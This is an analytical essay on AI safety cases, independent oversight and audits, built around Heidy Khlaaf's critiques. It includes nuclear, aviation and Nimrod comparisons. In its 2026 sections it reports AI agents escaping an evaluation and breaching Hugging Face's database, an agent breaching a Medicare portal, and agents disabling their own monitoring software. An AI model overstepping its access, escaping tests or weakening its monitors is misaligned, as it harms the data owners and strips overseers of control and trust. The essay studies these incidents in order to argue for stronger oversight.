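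| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A fourth layer hardly helps, because the shared failures alone keep the rate at 1% or above. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth helps far more, bringing the three-layer figure down to about 0.2%. A company that wants credit for three layers would therefore have to test them together, and in particular try whatever defeats one layer on the other two.

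Real attackers increase the risk because they look for the shared weakness and can try again. Even if earlier attempts didn't affect the odds of later ones, someone making 100 attempts would get through the independent stack about 10% of the time and the stack with the shared weakness about two-thirds of the time.

### The defence of safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case much as Khlaaf does, including that it must concern a given context of use. They think the method suits frontier AI because the developer has to make the argument and can choose the evidence, so a regulator does not have to prescribe tests that may be out of date within a year. Companies can also start writing safety cases before any law requires them. They accept that much work remains before decisions can rely heavily on these cases.

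Khlaaf had praised the same flexibility in her NTIA comments, where she recommended safety cases because they let a licence holder choose how to satisfy the regulator's goals. The disagreement is over voluntary cases that no regulator will read. Buhl and colleagues see them as practice for regulation, while Khlaaf and Myers West fear that people will mistake anything called a safety case for proof of compliance. Either view could be right, depending on whether anyone outside the company can see the case and reject it.

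Safety engineers at the University of York offer a second defence. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2025) propose a structure for safety cases that covers everything from narrow tools to frontier models. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, joins the technical argument to the social one, and follows established safety practice. The structure treats an assessment of a frontier model's hazardous behaviour as one part of the case for the whole system in its setting, which answers much of Khlaaf's complaint about judging models in the abstract.

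In a footnote, Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that the BIG Argument tries to fix such shortcomings, but they fault it for lacking concrete risk thresholds and for letting "AI advisors" decide what risk is acceptable. The first objection contradicts their criticism of DeepMind, because if thresholds have to come from outside the safety case, a template for safety cases should not be expected to supply them. The second is consistent with the rest of their argument, since it objects to advisers making a decision that Starr reserved for society.

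Bloomfield and Rushby, whose account of aircraft certification opened this history, come closest to a middle position. They worry that AI safety frameworks draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, give too little detail about which risks are tolerable, and rely on methods with no theory to explain why a model will behave well. Khlaaf largely shares these worries, although Bloomfield's view is not fully independent of hers, since the two have written together on assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend assurance cases as the way forward. Their version requires "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false, and the developer has to answer each one. Khlaaf and Myers West cite this technique as the established answer to confirmation bias, the tendency of people writing a safety case to look only for evidence in its favour.

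### The Nimrod safety case

Established industries do not always manage this either. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

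BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave found that competent work on it would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. The defence firm QinetiQ, which was supposed to be the independent adviser, signed off the work without checking it properly.

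The Nimrod case had the structure, the standards and the nominally independent reviewer that Khlaaf finds missing from the AI companies' frameworks. The companies would therefore need to do more than use her vocabulary correctly or hire an outside reviewer who depends on the project's goodwill. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of confirming that there were none. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and operate the aircraft.

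## Independent oversight, outside audits and the incidents of 2026 (late 2025 to December 2026)

By 2025 Khlaaf believed that separate regulators were coming under pressure even in nuclear power, the industry she most often holds up as a model. AI companies wanted nuclear plants to supply an extra 5 to 50 gigawatts for their data centres by 2028. A large conventional reactor produces at most about one gigawatt, and new plants often take ten to twenty years to develop. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that this mismatch led to efforts to speed up licensing at the expense of safety.

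### Faster licensing for nuclear plants

Some of these efforts change the rules. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a May 2025 White House order on reforming the NRC as an example of pressure to reconsider two long-standing principles. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of harm. The other is "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is closely related to ALARP. They object that nobody has a well-tested replacement for either. They also think that the changes reduce the regulator's independence and that AI companies create conflicts of interest by investing in their own nuclear suppliers.

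The objection about missing evidence is sound, but the case complicates Khlaaf's view that society should set the tolerance for risk. An elected government that relaxes a radiation limit has a better claim to speak for society than an AI company that chooses its own threshold. Her complaint must therefore be that the government acted without evidence and weakened the body that could have pointed this out.

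Other efforts use language models to write the licensing documents. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, says that AI trained on past licensing data lets engineers draft permits "more quickly, ready for review and refinement", and promises a cheaper route to approval. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that engineers use licensing to work out why a plant is safe, compare designs and explain the result. They argue that generated text does none of this for the engineers, and that a small mistake in it could have catastrophic consequences. They add that giving commercial models access to sensitive nuclear data could help someone build a weapon.

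How much is lost depends on how engineers divide the work between themselves and the model. If they have finished their analysis and use the model to assemble cross-references, they lose very little. If the model proposes the safety argument and they only check it, they may end up treating the case as paperwork, as the Nimrod team did without any AI. Guerra and Khlaaf go too far in calling the promised savings "impossible". A trial on real applications could settle whether the savings are achievable, if it counted the reviewers' time and the errors that reached the regulator.

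### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Khlaaf and Myers West had criticised the wording of individual companies' frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a broader check in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published their reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

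Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would reach 54%, and the other 46 points would require commitments that no company has made.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best of every company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
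| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they did not already know about. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Khlaaf and Myers West had said something similar about Anthropic's "affirmative case". Most companies' plans for a system that escapes human control described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

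The scores support Khlaaf's charge, but they aren't entirely independent evidence. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, is also the lead author of the framework they used as a benchmark. Anyone who scores AI companies against nuclear and aviation practice will find that they fall short. The scores also measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

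Their finding about vague language matters more now that the law refers to these documents. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate." Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together. In April 2026, Thomas reported in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic had given up a safety guarantee for new models and had cited competitors when explaining why.

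### What an outside audit can establish

Scoring a company's published document cannot show whether the company follows it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes how outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies, or on evaluators the companies hire to test finished products. Under a January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI developers, independent experts would examine confidential information inside the company, check its specific claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. Khlaaf had called for auditors to check such claims in her 2023 comments to the NTIA.

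The proposal grades audits on four assurance levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and can establish whether certain claims about a given version were true at that time. At the second and third, they have more time and deeper access, so they can judge how the company works as well as what it has built. The fourth is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and only at this level could an outsider rule out that the company had hidden a dangerous model or improved its practices just for the audit.

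Khlaaf wants more than access. QinetiQ had access to the Nimrod safety case and still signed it off without a proper check. An auditor whom the company selects, pays and can replace may hesitate to fail it, however many documents the auditor sees. A regulator's own inspector would be independent even at the first level, but would learn less. Auditors do not decide at any level how much risk is acceptable, so an audit could confirm that a company meets a limit it chose itself.

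Finding enough independent people would also be difficult. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that would create outside verification of frontier models, notes that most of the expertise is currently inside the companies. It argues that legal demand for verification would create a profession, as happened with financial auditing. In the meantime, many auditors would be former employees. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, found that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from it. Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI, shows that a former employee can become a severe critic.

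### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an evaluation and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg in September that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the models reached the data.

Security specialists mostly back Khlaaf. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar lessons from the breach, including isolating whatever executes code and monitoring the credentials that let an intruder go further. It considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new, but not its techniques. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blames OpenAI for a missing protection and Hugging Face for a vulnerable database, and quotes a TechCrunch report of a misconfiguration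 by OpenAI. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* describes the whole affair as a chain of poor human decisions.

Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, says the model followed its instructions, but by routes that no one had foreseen and "through gaps nobody knew were there". If so, a list of known hazards would not have included those gaps. But isolation is useful because engineers who cut a test system off from the internet don't need to know which gap it would have used. Khlaaf is probably right that known methods would have contained this breach, though speed may make the next one harder to contain. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

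The breach also exposes a gap in plans to test models before release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that rules tied to release dates do not account for how heavily companies use their newest models internally. In this case, the harm happened during testing. An inspector would have had to examine OpenAI's test environment before the evaluation began, just as nuclear inspectors examine the plant as well as the finished software.

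### "Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate"

In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body of their own to test advanced models before deployment, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI confirmed that work was under way, eNCA reported in *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, reported that Altman defended self-regulation at a business conference that week while calling the public's fears justified.

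In "Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate", published in *Nature* on 22 September, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as high-risk industries from aviation to banking do. Unlike the Nimrod's adviser, an outside reviewer backed by penalties has leverage over a company that ignores the review.

Other critics of the FINRA plan shared this worry. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fortune (2026) that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear plan for moving beyond it. Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the companies' decisions have to serve the public interest.

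The comparison with finance supports Khlaaf's case more than the companies'. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a government agency. A voluntary association of AI developers would lack the features that make this arrangement work. Thomas proposes keeping those features, with the industry writing binding rules under government oversight. This would give Khlaaf the penalties she wants and some of the independence, but the companies would still draft the limits on risk.

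### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

Some of Khlaaf's best evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An operator in nuclear power or aviation would have had to report a serious incident to a regulator much sooner.

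*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. A safety engineer would say the monitor was not independent of the system it was supposed to watch. One fault could both cause the bad behaviour and switch off the safeguard against it, which is worse than the shared weaknesses in the layered filters discussed earlier.

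OpenAI did publish these cases, and in September it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, according to its safety chief Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The decision is evidence against the claim that commercial interest always prevails over safety. But it doesn't meet Khlaaf's standard, because OpenAI wrote and graded the tests itself and could legally have released the model anyway.

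Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Khlaaf's colleague Boyan Milanov had said in September that the industry's calls for regulation are attempts to set its own standards. That description fits the voluntary testing body better than Amodei's proposal, which would give the power to block training to someone outside the industry. If Congress passed the proposal as described, it would answer much of the *Nature* article. Someone would still have to set the tolerance for risk, and a company that helps draft the law could influence that too.

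### The Riemann hypothesis and the difference between capability and reliability

Khlaaf's view of the companies is easier to defend than one of her claims about the technology. She and Myers West wrote in their 2025 paper that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

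No training data contained a proof, because none existed. Alpöge guided the approach, so Claude did not work alone, but the claim as Khlaaf and Myers West put it is wrong. They could say instead that the model recombined techniques it had learned, but human mathematicians do that too, and a regulator could not learn from this weaker claim what these systems can't do.

Khlaaf's safety argument is mostly about reliability, meaning how often a system works when someone needs it, and the proof provides little evidence about that. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, and a checker rejects every wrong one, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%.

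The first model can produce a historic result because a checker catches its errors. Now suppose a hospital uses a far more reliable model, one that is right 99% of the time, without such a checker. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day, about ten will be wrong, and nobody will know which. As a safety function, the model would be on the border between the lowest two integrity levels.

Engineers can gain some of the mathematicians' advantage in critical systems by having a model write software along with a proof that it meets its specification. Khlaaf's doctorate was in this kind of proof. But a proof checker cannot detect a wrong specification, and the aircraft accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby examined came from wrong or missing requirements. A hospital also has no formal definition of a good referral to check against.

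Khlaaf told *Nature*'s reporters in September that low reliability in life-or-death settings worries her much more than the technology wiping out humanity, a threat she called "fear-mongering". The Riemann proof somewhat weakens her dismissal of that threat, because a system that fails often can still do something extraordinary if it can easily retry. This applies to an attacker as much as to a mathematician.

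### Whether extinction claims have to be falsifiable

The argument about extinction had become front-page news that month. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts both. Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments", and that people must be able to prove or disprove them.

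Hubinger's estimate does have this problem. If humanity survives the decade, someone who began by thinking the true chance of extinction was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% should still give the higher figure a probability of about 47%. Survival is likely under both figures, so it barely helps to distinguish them, and extinction would leave nobody to record the result.

Others had made similar complaints. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says that the best-known book arguing for extinction relies on parables instead of evidence, though Mechanize builds AI and has an interest in the answer. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. He objects that people in the extinction debate name the hazard only as "AI".

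Masley (2026), in *AI safety "isn't scientific" but that doesn't matter much*, accepts that nobody can test these forecasts now, but argues that the same is true of forecasts of a war with China and of the theory of nuclear deterrence, and that governments cannot ignore either. Stelling and colleagues add a reason not to wait for measured failure rates. Established industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but an irreversible accident offers no second attempt, so a regulator who required a failure rate before acting would have to wait until the catastrophe had happened.

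That is a good answer to anyone who demands a track record. Khlaaf demands evidence and concrete examples, and her own field has a way to meet that demand. American engineers had almost no severe reactor accidents to count when they produced the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, so they estimated the likelihood of one by working through the sequences of failures that could lead to it. Guerra and Khlaaf describe this as a fundamental shift in nuclear safety, although the data were uncertain, the study missed causes such as earthquakes, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. Khlaaf's team reasoned similarly when it rated the hazards of Codex from capability tests.

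Davila Montenegro (2026) asks for much the same thing in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. He writes that researchers can study the mechanisms and test the components, but that a credible forecast must include its assumptions and the observations that would change it. He also warns against multiplying guessed probabilities when the steps may be linked.

Part of the extinction argument becomes testable when it is broken up like this. Researchers can measure how often an agent escapes a test environment, disables its monitor or hides what it has done, and OpenAI's disclosures show that agents have already done the first two. There is no comparable evidence for the later steps, from an agent loose on a network to the death of everyone, and Khlaaf is entitled to ask for it. But her own standards place the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system, so a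 developer could not use this lack of evidence to show that its model is safe.
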